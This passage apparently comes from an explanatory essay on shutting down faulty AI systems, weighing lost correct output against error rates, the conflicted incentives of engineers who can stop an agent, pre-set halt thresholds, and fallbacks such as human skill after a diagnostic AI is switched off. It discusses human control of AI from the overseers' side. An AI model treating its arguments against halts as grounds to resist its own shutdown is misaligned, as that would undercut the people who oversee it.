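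The strongest objection to a halt is that it blocks every correct output along with the wrong ones. An error rate five times the normal level can still be too low to justify that. In the example, an AI that errs on 5 percent of outputs gains 0.7 per output. An organization that shut it down at the first sign of trouble would usually lose more than it saved, unless it could fix the fault quickly or the failures shared a cause likely to produce a much worse failure. The organization might instead stop only the affected part, such as deletions on one server.

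The people who can stop a system are often those who would suffer most if it stopped. An engineer with a deadline has little reason to shut down an agent that the whole company relies on. The organization can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance how many failures will trigger a halt, and by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the agent's output. A program can apply the rule, and a person can decide when the system may restart.

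Stopping an AI also requires a fallback. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, which could be worse than letting it finish. A hospital that switches off its diagnostic AI needs doctors who can still make the diagnoses, and the colonoscopy study suggests they may have lost some of that skill. Short, planned shutdowns would show whether people can take over and give them practice before a real failure.
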